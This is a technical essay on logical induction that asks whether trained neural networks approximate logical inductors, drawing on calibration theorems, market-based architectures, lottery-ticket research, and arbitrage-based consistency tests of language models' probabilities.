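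Instead of a deductive process, this version uses programs that each search for a proof of one sentence and halt if they find it. If the program for φ holds 8 cents in cash and all its shares together cost 6 cents, the market probability of φ is 75 percent. A separate program searches for a proof of "not φ". If neither sentence has a proof, neither program halts and both sets of shares are worthless, as in the intuitionistic market.

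The proposal's author admits to not knowing whether this system really performs logical induction. The proposal doesn't specify who owns the shares at the start or what happens if a trader refuses to sell its shares. A commenter asked whether prices would come from a fixed point or an auction. The commenter also pointed out that many different programs can search for a proof of the same sentence, so one sentence can have several prices.

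The commenter's main objection is that rewards shrink as sentences become more complex. Suppose trader $i$ starts with $2^{-i}$ dollars, and the programs for a sequence of provable sentences are in places 10, 20, 30 and so on. If the market always prices their shares at half of what they will pay, a trader that buys all of them makes less than 0.05 cents in total. In LIA, a trader would make 50 cents per sentence from the same mispricing, so LIA has to correct it to prevent unlimited profit.

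The problem also affects simple sentences. With these starting amounts, all the cash in the market adds up to 1 dollar, so no trader can win more than that unless somebody adds money from outside. The logical induction criterion rules out only unlimited gains, so here it would allow any prices. The proposal would need a different definition of exploitation before anyone could prove that its prices improve over time.

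## The conjecture that trained neural networks approximate logical inductors

All the systems described so far have to be built for the purpose. Ordinary neural networks trained to predict something may already behave roughly like logical inductors, which would avoid that work. A network computes its output using many numbers called weights, and training changes the weights step by step to reduce a measure of error called the loss.

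The conjecture combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The behavioural claim is that simple traders could not keep profiting from a network's successive predictions. The structural claim is that the parts of a network compete for influence the way traders compete for money.

Nobody seems to have stated the behavioural claim in the terms of logical induction. The nearest statement comes from research on calibration. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) assume that training leaves no "easy wins", meaning that a language model will already have learned any simple change to its probabilities that would lower its loss. They call the assumption plausible because it is fairly weak, but they don't prove it.

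The structural claim appears mostly in online discussions of AI safety. Participants suggest that a large network may work like a collection of hypotheses that compete to determine the output, though they usually offer this as a simplified picture rather than a finding. One sceptic replied that gradient descent should remove any part that passed bad inputs to the others.

### Turning a profit into a correction

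The best argument for the behavioural claim is a few lines of algebra. Suppose a network answers yes-or-no questions with a probability $p$, and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. A trader sees $p$ and buys $T(p)$ shares, where $T(p)$ is between $-1$ and $1$ and a negative value means selling. Let $g$ be the trader's average profit per question, which is the average of $T(p)(y-p)$.

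The trader's orders show how to improve the network. Add $g\,T(p)$ to every prediction, so that the price rises where the trader buys and falls where it sells. Writing $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over questions, the new squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-p-gT)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(y-p)^2\big]-2g^2+g^2\,\mathbb{E}[T^2]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[(y-p)^2\big]-g^2 .$$

If a new prediction falls below 0 or above 1, moving it to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, reduces the error further.

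Suppose the network assigns a 70 percent probability to yes on half of all questions, and the answer to those is yes 60 percent of the time. A trader that sells one share at 70 cents on each of them makes 10 cents per sale on average, or 5 cents per question overall, so $g=0.05$. The correction lowers the 70 percent to 65 percent and reduces the average squared error by 0.00375, which is more than the guaranteed 0.0025. Lowering it to 60 percent would reduce the error by 0.005.

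Conversely, if no correction of this kind would lower the squared error by more than 0.0025, no such trader can make more than 5 cents per question. Smaller profits are harder to rule out. Limiting profit to 1 cent requires that no correction lower the error by more than 0.0001, and for a tenth of a cent the threshold is 0.000001. A network that always predicts 50 percent has a squared error of 0.25, so these are very small differences.

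*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) uses this algebra to prove a theorem about the bettors described earlier for K29, who look only at the price, trade at most one share and change their orders smoothly. If the best of these bettors makes $g$ dollars per question, some equally smooth correction to the network's predictions lowers the squared error by at least $g^2$, and none lowers it by more than $2g$. So a network is nearly calibrated if and only if smooth corrections can improve it only slightly.

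Developers usually train language models on a different loss, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. Like squared error, it is a proper loss, which means the true probability minimises it on average. In the cross-entropy version of the theorem, if a bettor profits by 5 cents per question, a correction can lower the loss by at least 0.005.

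### When minimising the loss fails

Minimising a proper loss does not guarantee calibration. Błasiok and colleagues show this with logistic regression, which passes a linear function of its input through an S-shaped curve. In their example, half the cases have the label 0 and inputs spread evenly from −3 to 1, and the other half have the label 1 and inputs spread evenly from −1 to 3. The label is therefore always 0 for inputs below −1, equally likely to be 0 or 1 between −1 and 1, and always 1 above 1.

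The best-fitting curve rises smoothly from 50 percent at an input of 0 to about 81 percent at an input of 1, although the true probability is 50 percent throughout that range. A trader that sells whenever the price is between 50 and 81 cents makes about 17 cents per share. This profit remains even though the fit minimizes the loss exactly, because the corrected curve would need a flat middle and sudden jumps, which logistic regression cannot produce.

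A few extra layers can compute a smooth correction to a neural network's output, so a network with more layers than it needs can probably represent its own corrected version. Błasiok and colleagues give a heuristic argument that training would then have found the correction.

They prove a result for idealised training that minimises the squared error plus a penalty for complexity. Suppose each unit of complexity adds 0.0001 to the penalty and every permitted correction adds at most one unit. Then no bettor in the family can make more than 1 cent per question against the best network, since correcting the error behind any larger profit would reduce the squared error by more than it increased the penalty.

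The theory also suggests why calibration has varied between generations of networks. The image classifiers of the mid-2010s fitted small training sets almost perfectly, so reducing their loss on the training data no longer reduced their loss on new images, and their probabilities were poorly calibrated. Large language models see most of their training text about once, so their loss on that text is nearly the same as their loss on new text.

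### Traders that read the question

A bettor whose only input is the price is much weaker than a trader in logical induction, because the trader can tell a claim about primes from a claim about sums. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) allows bettors that are small networks and take both the question and the price as inputs.

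Suppose the bettor has at most $k$ nodes (the units that make up a network) and the forecaster has $n$. If the bettor makes more than $g$ dollars per question, attaching it to the forecaster gives a network with about $n+k$ nodes whose squared error is more than $g^2$ lower than the forecaster's. This network is also bigger, so its lower error doesn't yet show that the forecaster was badly trained. But the lowest achievable error never rises with size and always lies between 0 and 1, so it can fall sharply only at a limited number of sizes. At every other size, a large profit means that a better network of the same size exists.

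The exact statement is that, for all but at most $(k+2)/\alpha$ sizes, no bettor can make more than $\sqrt{\alpha+\varepsilon}$ dollars per question against a forecaster whose squared error is within $\varepsilon$ of the best for its size. With $k=1{,}000$, $\alpha=0.0025$ and $\varepsilon=0.0011$, the limit is 6 cents per question, and at most 400,800 sizes are exceptions. If a designer picks a size at random from one to a billion nodes, the chance of picking an exception is at most about 0.04 percent.

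This is the closest thing to a theorem that trained networks withstand a trader class, but it has a large gap because it assumes that training gets near the best possible error for the network's size. According to the paper, the result does not apply to particular training methods such as stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, which uses a small sample of the data for each step. The bettors are also small relative to the forecaster, whereas a polynomial-time trader may use more computation each day while a finished network stays the same size.

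Another difficulty is that a language model outputs probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), not a price for each answer. The probability of the answer "Paris" is spread over "Paris", "It's Paris" and every other string that means the same. Nakkiran and colleagues group strings by meaning and define the model's confidence as the total probability of the most likely group. They prove that this confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction that depends on it can lower the cross-entropy.

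To bring 70 percent confidence down to 60, for instance, the model would multiply the probability of every string in the top group by about 0.64 and then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. But it writes one token at a time, so it has to start adjusting at the first token, before it has generated an answer. It can do this only if it can already estimate how likely it is to end up in each group. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that a model will be well calibrated when it can estimate this from the question alone, and their experiments broadly support the prediction. They have proved only weaker versions of two steps in their full argument.

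### Do the parts of a network trade?

The structural claim is exactly right for the simplest kind of network. Suppose a network multiplies each input feature $x_j$ by a weight $\theta_j$, adds up the results and squashes the sum into a probability $p$. With a step size of $\eta$, one step of gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss changes each weight by

$$\eta\,x_j\,(y-p).$$

A trader that buys $x_j$ shares at price $p$ wins $x_j(y-p)$ dollars, so if the weights start at zero, each weight equals $\eta$ times its trader's total winnings so far. A feature's weight therefore increases when its trader makes money, much as K29 weights each bettor's orders by past winnings.

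Even here, the resemblance to LIA is partial. Nothing in the network corresponds to a budget, and a trader that has lost money gets a negative weight, which reverses the effect of its trades on the network's output. In a network with many layers, the features are the outputs of earlier layers, which training keeps changing, so no weight applies to the same trader long enough for that trader to build up a record.

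*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) connects markets with deep networks more directly. It describes a market in which agents bid for the right to act on the current state. The highest bidder pays the previous owner, changes the state and collects any reward. One of the paper's theorems shows that for every fully connected network of a standard kind, some market of this type performs the same computation. In that market, the state is the list of numbers passing through the network, and each agent is a fixed set of weights for one layer.

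The construction gives wealth only to agents that carry the network's own weights, so these agents have no funded competitors. A three-layer network becomes three agents acting in turn. The proof does not rely on training, so it also covers networks with random weights. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh say explicitly that the market's training method differs from backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how each weight affects the loss. They argue that markets generalise networks, not that trained networks contain markets.

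They also extend an earlier observation by John Wentworth that prices in a settled market follow the same rule as backpropagation. If one more unit of an input yields three units of a product that sells for 2 dollars each, a producer will pay up to 6 dollars for that input. Backpropagation multiplies sensitivities along a chain of layers in the same way. However, these prices measure how much an internal quantity affects the final result, not how likely a sentence is to be true.

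Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that the market has practical drawbacks. Testing large numbers of simple agents is less efficient than following gradients, and the program has to store many more agents than the network has parts. They also list guarantees like those of logical induction among the results still to be proved.

### The lottery ticket comparison

The idea that a network contains many competing candidates usually comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2018. They trained a network, deleted the smallest weights, reset the rest to their original random values, and repeated this. On a standard test of handwritten-digit recognition, a network with 21.1 percent of the weights learned faster and was more accurate than the full one. A network with 3.6 percent did almost as well as the full one. They called these small networks winning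 tickets.

If tickets are like traders, training might act like a market that moves influence towards the good ones. But that requires more than the existence of winning tickets. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, an online survey of the research, separates the hypothesis from a stronger conjecture that Frankle and Carbin proposed in the same paper but called untested, that gradient descent seeks out and trains a well-initialised subset of the weights. The survey finds the hypothesis well supported and the conjecture unsettled.

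Zhou and colleagues later found that deleting the right weights from an untrained network was enough to classify up to 86 percent of the digits correctly, and Ramanujan and colleagues then matched the accuracy of ordinary training by deletion alone. Wentworth objects that these results support the conjecture less than they seem to, because choosing what to delete is itself a powerful form of optimisation. Before the deletion, a subnetwork that could recognise dogs is still connected to everything else, so its nodes don't respond to dogs and nothing makes gradient descent strengthen them. In a logical inductor, by contrast, a trader with a good strategy makes money as soon as it starts trading.

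The original finding also holds less well in larger image networks, where the subnetworks reached full accuracy only when researchers reset the weights to values from early in training instead of their initial values. Training had already shaped those weights, so these subnetworks are not tickets that the network contained at initialization.

The comparison would be loose even if the conjecture were true, because a ticket is a complete candidate that makes a prediction for every input, while a trader can trade only on the few sentences it understands. This selective trading is what allows logical induction to combine scraps of knowledge. The survey mentions Daniel Filan's proposal to test the conjecture itself by checking whether pruning after training and pruning before training pick out nearly the same subnetwork. A test of the market analogy would also have to show that a component loses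 influence when its own predictions fail.

### Why a market description is always available

The theorem described earlier from Wentworth's *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* limits what a structural discovery could prove. If a set of traders cannot exploit some prices, those are also the prices of a market made up of those traders and one extra participant who takes the other side of all their trades. If the traders' combined gains never exceed 30 dollars in any plausible world, the extra participant can cover its losses forever with a budget of 31 dollars. No budget would be enough if the traders could exploit the prices.

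The proof applies whether the prices come from a lookup table, a formula or a neural network, provided that the traders cannot exploit them. So once we have established that some set of traders cannot exploit a network's prices, it follows that the network can be described as a market, and producing that description adds no further evidence. Most of the description's content would be in the extra participant, whose orders the proof derives from everybody else's.

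Finding actual traders inside a network, meaning components with something like accounts, would still let a researcher predict which of them would gain influence on new data and test the prediction by interfering with one. Wentworth's theorem doesn't help locate them, because it constructs the market outside the network.

### Training scores text

The squared-error argument covers only questions whose answers are scored in training. A language model learns to predict what people wrote, and people write opinions about open mathematical problems. If 90 percent of the texts that take a position on a conjecture call it true, training won't correct a model that says "true" 90 percent of the time, whether or not the conjecture is true. In logical induction, whether a trader gains depends on the deductive process, so mathematicians' opinions affect prices only if some trader makes money by following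 them.

The reply is that text contains a great deal of settled mathematics. Training on worked exercises, tables, and programs with their outputs rewards a model for predicting the truth, or nearly so. A model that learns to predict the answers to exercises before it can work them out in full is doing something like learning ahead of proof. Nakkiran and colleagues found that models trained only to predict text were calibrated, as expected, on mathematical word problems when they answered immediately. This supports the behavioural claim for questions like those in the training text. The argument leaves open whether the behaviour generalises to sentences that nobody has settled.

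Developers can also score truth directly by rewarding correct answers after the first stage of training, but the usual reward is not a proper loss. Suppose a model gives one answer a 60 percent chance of being right and another 40 percent. It earns the reward 52 percent of the time if it draws answers in those proportions, and 60 percent if it always gives the first answer. The reward therefore pushes the model's stated preference towards certainty. A trader that sells the first answer at nearly 1 dollar makes about 40 cents per question on average. Rewarding stated probabilities with a proper loss would avoid this.

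### Imperfect optimisation

The objection that training a deep network is not a convex problem, and so isn't expected to find the lowest possible loss, is weaker than it looks. Logistic regression is convex and reaches its exact minimum, yet in the earlier example it still left a trader a profit of 17 cents a share. In one respect, the theorem about price-only bettors requires less than a global minimum, since it is enough that no simple correction to the output would help much.

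Training can also converge without meeting that condition, because gradient descent stops when no small change to the weights reduces the loss, and a useful correction might need a large coordinated change. Błasiok and colleagues expect modern networks to meet the condition because a few extra layers could make such a correction and good training would find so easy an improvement, but their argument is heuristic. Nakkiran and colleagues test a related idea by training a small add-on to predict a model's distribution of answers. Models whose distributions were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

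After any realistic training, a network is likely to still make errors that a trader could profit from on rare questions. Suppose a trader recognises one question in a million and makes 50 cents on it. Correcting the network on those questions would lower the average squared error by only 0.00000025, so training could easily leave them uncorrected. If those questions kept coming, a logical inductor would eventually have to change its prices, because otherwise the trader would make unlimited money.

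### One finished model, an endless sequence

The logical induction criterion concerns prices over infinitely many days, but a finished model is a single fixed function. The model fails the criterion if a trader can make any positive average profit per question at its prices, because the total grows without bound. Even a hundredth of a cent per question adds up to 100 dollars after a million questions. The calibration theorems limit only average profits, so at best they show that a fixed model meets a weaker criterion up to a stated error.

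*Approximate Solomonoff Induction (2026)* studies the corresponding problem for Solomonoff induction, whose total squared error is finite in every computable environment. The paper proves that a learned predictor keeps a finite bound in each environment if its total expected excess loss over the ideal predictor is limited. Limiting this total is a much stronger condition than limiting the error per question. No comparable theorem seems to exist for logical induction, and such a theorem could not allow even a small constant error. If a network's prices were always 1 cent below a logical inductor's, a trader could buy proved sentences and make at least 1 cent a day forever.

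One could instead consider a network that never stops learning. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) studies gradient descent with a constant step size on an endless sequence of arbitrary data. It shows that, for several standard losses, the average gradient tends to zero. In the one-layer network, the gradient for each weight is minus the winnings of its trader, so the average winnings of each of these traders also tend to zero.

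The total can still grow. Suppose the network has one constant feature and a step size of 0.1, and every event happens. The corresponding trader buys one share each round. It has won about 46 dollars after 1,000 rounds and 115 after a million, and its winnings never stop growing, although each further dollar takes longer. With squared error and no squashing, the weight is itself the price and stays between 0 and 1, so at a step size of 0.2 the trader that always buys can never win more than 5 dollars.

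That limit protects against only one trader. If the events alternate, the same rule soon settles on a price of 44 cents for each event that happens and 56 cents for each one that doesn't. A trader that buys below 50 cents and sells above makes about 56 cents every round. To prevent this, the network would need a feature that tracks this trader's orders, just as a market needs the right trader in its class.

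Low regret, the guarantee that Chen and Vaughan derived from market makers, doesn't close the gap either. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that predictions can match the best constant forecast in squared error and still be badly biased. Suppose half of all events happen, and a forecaster gives 29 percent to each event that happens and 0 to each one that doesn't. The squared error is about 0.25, the same as forecasting 50 percent every time. But a trader who buys one share in every event at these prices pays about 15 cents on average for shares worth 50 cents on average. Angelopoulos and colleagues also point out that when the loss isn't convex, the average gradient can tend to zero while the loss stays far from its minimum, so their condition guarantees little about how accurate a deep network will be.

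### Wording and the current price

A logical inductor has one price for each sentence on each day, while a language model's probability for a claim also depends on how the question is worded. If a model gives 60 percent to a claim in one wording and 70 percent to an equivalent wording, a trader who can buy and sell $1 contracts at those prices can buy the first and sell the second for a sure profit of 10 cents. Nakkiran and colleagues group answers by meaning, which removes differences in how the model phrases its reply but not differences in how the question is worded.

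LIA has a mild form of this problem, since it may price φ and "not not φ" differently for any finite time, but a trader that compares the two eventually forces the prices together. Training could correct a network in the same way. If the network gives two wordings of a claim 60 and 70 percent, moving both to 65 percent lowers the sum of their squared errors by 0.005 whether the claim is true or false, so the correction doesn't require knowing the answer. But ordinary training doesn't compare a network's answers to two wordings of an unsettled claim, so this pressure is absent where it would be most useful. A developer could add such comparisons to the loss, and could treat a sentence and its negation in the same way.

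The last difference is that MarketMaker searches for a price at which the supertrader, reacting to that price, can gain almost nothing, whereas a network produces its number in one pass without accounting for how anybody would respond to it. A single pass gives no protection if the outcome depends on the price, as with the sentence χ that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. χ is true if the network outputs 45 percent and false if it outputs 55 percent, so both outputs are wrong.

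For most mathematical claims this matters little, because their truth does not depend on anyone's forecast. A network can then learn from past questions what MarketMaker would compute separately for each new one. This works only while new questions resemble the old ones. MarketMaker's bound holds for every sequence of questions, including one that an adversary chooses after studying the prices. But a trained network given an unfamiliar kind of question can keep losing money to the same trader until it is retrained.

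## Testing language models for exploitable probabilities

Researchers can test part of the behavioural claim directly by asking a language model for the probabilities of several logically related statements, treating the answers as prices, and computing how much a bettor could win for certain. If trained networks approximate logical inductors, simple bettors should win less as models get more training or more computation per answer.

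### Computing a guaranteed profit

Suppose a model gives a statement a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5. A bettor sells the model one share of each at those prices, for a total of $1.10, and each share pays $1 if its statement is true. Exactly one of the two is true, so the bettor pays out $1 and keeps 10 cents. This test doesn't require knowing which one is true, so it also works for events years away and for open mathematical problems.

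For larger sets of statements, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find the best combination of bets. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) limit the bettor to one share in total, bought or sold, and compute the largest guaranteed profit. The pair above then yields 5 cents, from selling half a share of each. This matches the smallest change that makes the answers consistent, which is to move each by 5 points, to 0.55 and 0.45.

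A language model has no single set of probabilities, so the result of a test depends on how the tester obtains them. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B on 480 pairs of a statement and its negation. When they read the probability of "yes" from the model's first output token, the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.29 on average, and the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 pairs. When they had the model write down a number instead, the average difference was 0.12.

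### Ten checks on forecasting questions

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and the reasoning model o1-mini. They started with 242 questions from prediction platforms and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All had known answers from mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. From these they built 500 sets of related questions for each of ten logical rules, and asked each model every question separately.

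Their bettor trades with the logarithmic market maker described earlier, with β = 1, so each sale lowers the price. In the example, the bettor sells until the prices fall from 60 and 50 cents to about 55 and 45, and the guaranteed profit is only about 1 cent. Paleka and colleagues count any profit of 1 cent or more as a failure. The measure is stricter for probabilities near 0 and 1. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 is also off from 1 by 0.10, but those probabilities yield a guaranteed profit of 5.7 cents.

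The table shows how often o1-mini failed each check on the platform questions. It also shows the correlation between the models' average violations and their squared forecasting errors. A positive correlation means more consistent models forecast better.

| Check | What the probabilities must satisfy | o1-mini failures | Correlation with error, platform questions | Correlation with error, news questions |
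|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | φ and "not φ" add up to 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings get the same probability | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If φ implies ψ, φ is no more probable than ψ | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | φ plus ψ equals "φ and ψ" plus "φ or ψ" | 65% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | "φ and ψ" lies in the range that φ and ψ allow | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "φ or ψ" lies in the range that φ and ψ allow | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
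| But | "φ or ψ" equals φ plus "ψ but not φ" | 60% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | φ times "ψ given φ" equals "φ and ψ" | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three statements | 30% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | φ equals its average over ψ and "not ψ" | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

Across all ten checks, the arbitrage measure's correlation with forecasting error was 0.62 on the platform questions and 0.49 on the news questions. A second measure, which compares each violation with the random error of a consistent forecaster, had correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. These figures come from a small group of models, and stronger models tend to do better on everything. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with forecasting error, so the arbitrage measure predicted accuracy only slightly better than MMLU did.

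### Newer models

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, on the next day's return of a stock. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probability of each of the 14 events made up of one, two or three ranges, using a separate session for each event. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined. If these probabilities are used as prices for shares that pay $1 when the event happens, a bettor who buys a third of a share of each range and sells a third of a share of the combination is certain to make 1.1 cents.

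Across 100 cases, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents against GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. The models' squared errors varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models ranked in a similar order on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

GPT-OSS-120B also became less consistent when the user mentioned irrelevant details, such as having had coffee or having a phone battery at 70 percent, and some such remarks raised the profit about tenfold. 95 percent of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions, so random variation was not the main cause of the inconsistency. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in one session, the answers became consistent enough that the profit almost disappeared, but users rarely ask that way.

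The linear program covers every combination of bets on the 14 events, but these are only a small, finite class of traders. Adding questions about two stocks at once raised GPT-OSS-120B's average profit by 0.24 cents. A logical inductor's prices have to withstand every polynomial-time trader, which is far more than any fixed list of questions can test.

### Effects of training and thinking time

The evidence that more training reduces the profit is mixed. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, borrows the idea of limited bettors from logical induction and restricts each one to a few statements, such as the premises and conclusion of a single inference. In a test planned in advance on four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the median profit was at most 2.4 cents, below the 5 cents that Dragonevskiy had set as the smallest amount worth pursuing.

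A later analysis of the same data found larger profits when the same question was asked in two formats, Russian yes/no and English true/false. The average profit per dollar staked was 15 cents for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 2 cents for the middle one and 6 cents for the largest, so it did not fall steadily with size. Further training on factual questions raised the smallest model's accuracy on new facts from 55 to 86 percent, but also raised the median profit on negations from 24 to 33 cents.

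In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 forecasting questions, rewarding it for accuracy and for well-chosen probabilities. The training also made the model's long-term predictions much more consistent, as measured by Paleka and colleagues' checks.

There is also a theoretical reason why training on text may never remove the profit. Dragonevskiy imagines a body of text by two equally prolific authors, the first of whom always asserts φ and the second "not φ". A passage in either author's usual style has a 60 percent chance of being by that author. A model that predicts this text perfectly therefore gives φ a probability of 60 percent in the first style and 40 percent in the second. A bettor can buy a share in φ at 40 cents and sell one at 60, for a sure profit of 20 cents.

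Dragonevskiy argues that a user's choice of format is no evidence about φ, in reply to the possible objection that the model is right to treat style as evidence about the author. The squared-error argument for the behavioural claim doesn't help here, because ordinary training never scores the same statement in two contexts together. The example shows that perfect training can leave a profit to be made, but not how much of the profit from real models has this cause.

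Most evidence on thinking time comes from yes-or-no answers rather than probabilities. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) used 350 families of reformulated logic questions. Built-in reasoning raised the share of families that GPT-5.4-mini answered consistently from 60.3 to 85.4 percent, while a prompt to think step by step raised it only to 61.7 percent. The larger GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6 percent without reasoning, and reasoning brought no overall gain. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 did better on nested negations but much worse on questions with words such as "all" and "some".

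### Consistent answers that are wrong

A model can easily be consistent without knowing which statements are true. It passes the negation check if it gives every statement and its negation 50 percent, or if it gives a false statement 100 percent and its negation 0 percent. Dragonevskiy found that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was close to certain about nearly everything, which accounts for part of its apparent consistency.

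Dragonevskiy also trained a small model to reduce the bettor's profit. In two of four runs, the model became consistent but did no better than chance on reasoning questions. Adding a penalty for errors on known facts largely prevented this. The median profit on negations was then 0.15 cents, compared with 28 cents for models trained only on the factual task, and accuracy was about the same. Logical induction likewise needs both traders that compare related sentences and traders that buy proved ones.

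Paleka and colleagues tried to improve forecasts by correcting them. Their program took GPT-4o-mini's answer to a question, generated related questions, and replaced the answer with the price the bettor would move it to. This made the model more consistent on the rules used for the correction, but not reliably on other rules, and it didn't reliably improve accuracy. The correction doesn't guarantee consistency either. If a question gets 50 percent, its paraphrase 60 and a paraphrase of that 70, the corrected values for the first two are about 55 and 65, still about 10 points apart.

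Moving the probabilities from 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.55 and 0.45 lowers their combined squared error by 0.005, whichever statement is true, but it can still raise the error on one of them. If the first statement is true, its own squared error rises from 0.16 to about 0.20, so the change worsens the score on a forecasting test that counts only the original question.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) got better results by using the reasoning behind each forecast. They gave GPT-5.1 web access and asked it 1,587 questions, along with related ones that another model had generated. Its probabilities for a question and its negation typically added up to about 0.22 more or less than 1. Moving the answers to the nearest consistent values lowered the squared error by 2.8 percent. A smaller model, trained to take both the forecasts and GPT-5.1's reasoning as input,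 lowered it by 9.3 percent and removed 82 to 90 percent of the inconsistency. Without the reasoning, it lowered the error by only 2.7 percent. Another method made the answers fully consistent but raised the squared error by 4 percent.

### Mathematical statements

Most of these tests concern future events or known facts, whereas logical induction is about statements that a reasoner could settle with enough computation. Nakkiran and colleagues found that models were calibrated on word problems they answered immediately, which is still among the closest evidence. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked models how likely open conjectures are to be true and compared the answers with later proofs and refutations.

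Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) studied a related question in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of settling, with a probability for each. The researchers excluded 13, mainly because these were already solved or badly stated. The model then tried the other 87 and settled nine.

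The model's average stated chance of success was 61.7 percent, but its success rate was 10.3 percent. Suppose a bettor had sold one share per prediction at the stated chance, with each share paying 1 dollar on success. The bettor would have received 53.67 dollars and paid out 9 dollars, a profit of 51 cents per share. The model's average squared error was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50 percent every time. Its stated chances were more useful for ranking, since a randomly chosen success had a higher stated chance than a randomly chosen failure about 71 percent of the time.

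These probabilities concern the model's ability to prove the conjectures, not whether they are true. A model could assign a high probability to a conjecture and a low probability to proving it. The model also chose the problems, which favours those whose difficulty it underestimated.

In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers and had GPT models try to settle them. The models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples, and 84 percent of these passed a check by another run of the same model. Conjectures like these allow a direct test, in which a researcher asks a model for the probability that each one is true before anyone tries to settle it. If the average answer for these 125 were 70 percent and all the proposed solutions were correct, only 44 percent of the conjectures would be true. A trader who sold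 the model one share in each conjecture at the model's own probability, with each share paying $1 if the conjecture is true, would then make an average of 26 cents per share.

That figure would not apply to conjectures in general, because some counterexamples are easy to find and others exploit an accidentally omitted condition. Statements that a program can settle later avoid this problem. For example, every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and these endings are about equally common. A tester could pick a large $n$ and ask for the last digit of the $n$th prime, without giving the model time to compute it. If the model gives each of the four endings a probability of 40 percent, a bettor who sells all four makes 60 cents whatever the answer is. If it gives 7 a probability of 70 percent and the others 10 percent each, the probabilities are consistent, but over many such questions a seller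 of "7" makes about 45 cents per share on average.

### Comparing a network with an ideal predictor

Another approach is to compare a network with an idealised method on the same task. In 2025 a theoretical computer scientist did this for Solomonoff induction in a one-week project, testing whether language models trained on ordinary text predict the output of random programs well. A poor result would have been evidence against the idea that such models approximate Solomonoff induction when they continue a sequence.

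The experiment used 10,000 binary sequences from randomly generated programs with limited running time. GPT-2 models of several sizes received only the digits so far and gave a probability for the next one. Their score was minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual next digit. The comparison included a network trained directly on such sequences and simple statistical models that predict from the last few digits.

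The specially trained network did best, but not by much. All the GPT-2 models easily beat the statistical models, although they had not been trained specifically for this task. Larger GPT-2 models were not consistently better, though they seemed to have a slight advantage on long sequences.

The specially trained network is a weak substitute for the ideal, since it had 52,000 training steps, while the original version of the method used 500,000. The true Solomonoff probabilities are uncomputable, so the experiment could not measure how far any model was from them. A good score also doesn't show how a model makes its predictions, and the researcher left open whether the models approximate Solomonoff induction or do something else that works on these sequences.

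The same design would be harder to use for logical induction. Solomonoff induction is the natural standard for predicting sequences produced by random programs, but no single list of prices is right for a logical inductor on a given day. A tester therefore has to check what traders can win instead of comparing prices with a reference list.

### A test across training checkpoints

Nobody seems to have tested a sequence of checkpoints (copies of a network saved at intervals during training) against traders that keep their holdings from one checkpoint to the next. Such a test would come closer to the logical induction criterion than any test of a finished model, because the criterion concerns how prices change over time.

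Suppose one checkpoint gives φ 40 percent and "not φ" 60 percent, the next gives them 60 and 40, and the probabilities keep swapping. Every checkpoint passes the negation check, but a trader that repeatedly buys φ at 40 cents and sells it at 60 makes 20 cents each time.

A researcher could treat each checkpoint as a day. Before looking at any prices, they would choose a set of mathematical statements, a fixed wording for each, a schedule for revealing the answers, and a list of traders with budgets. The statements should be unlikely to appear in the training text, but a program should be able to settle them. One trader could compare each statement with its negation, another could buy low and sell high across checkpoints, a third could buy statements once they are known to be true, and a fourth could follow a family of provable claims. After each checkpoint, the researcher would compute the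 lowest and highest value of each trader's holdings in the worlds that are still plausible.

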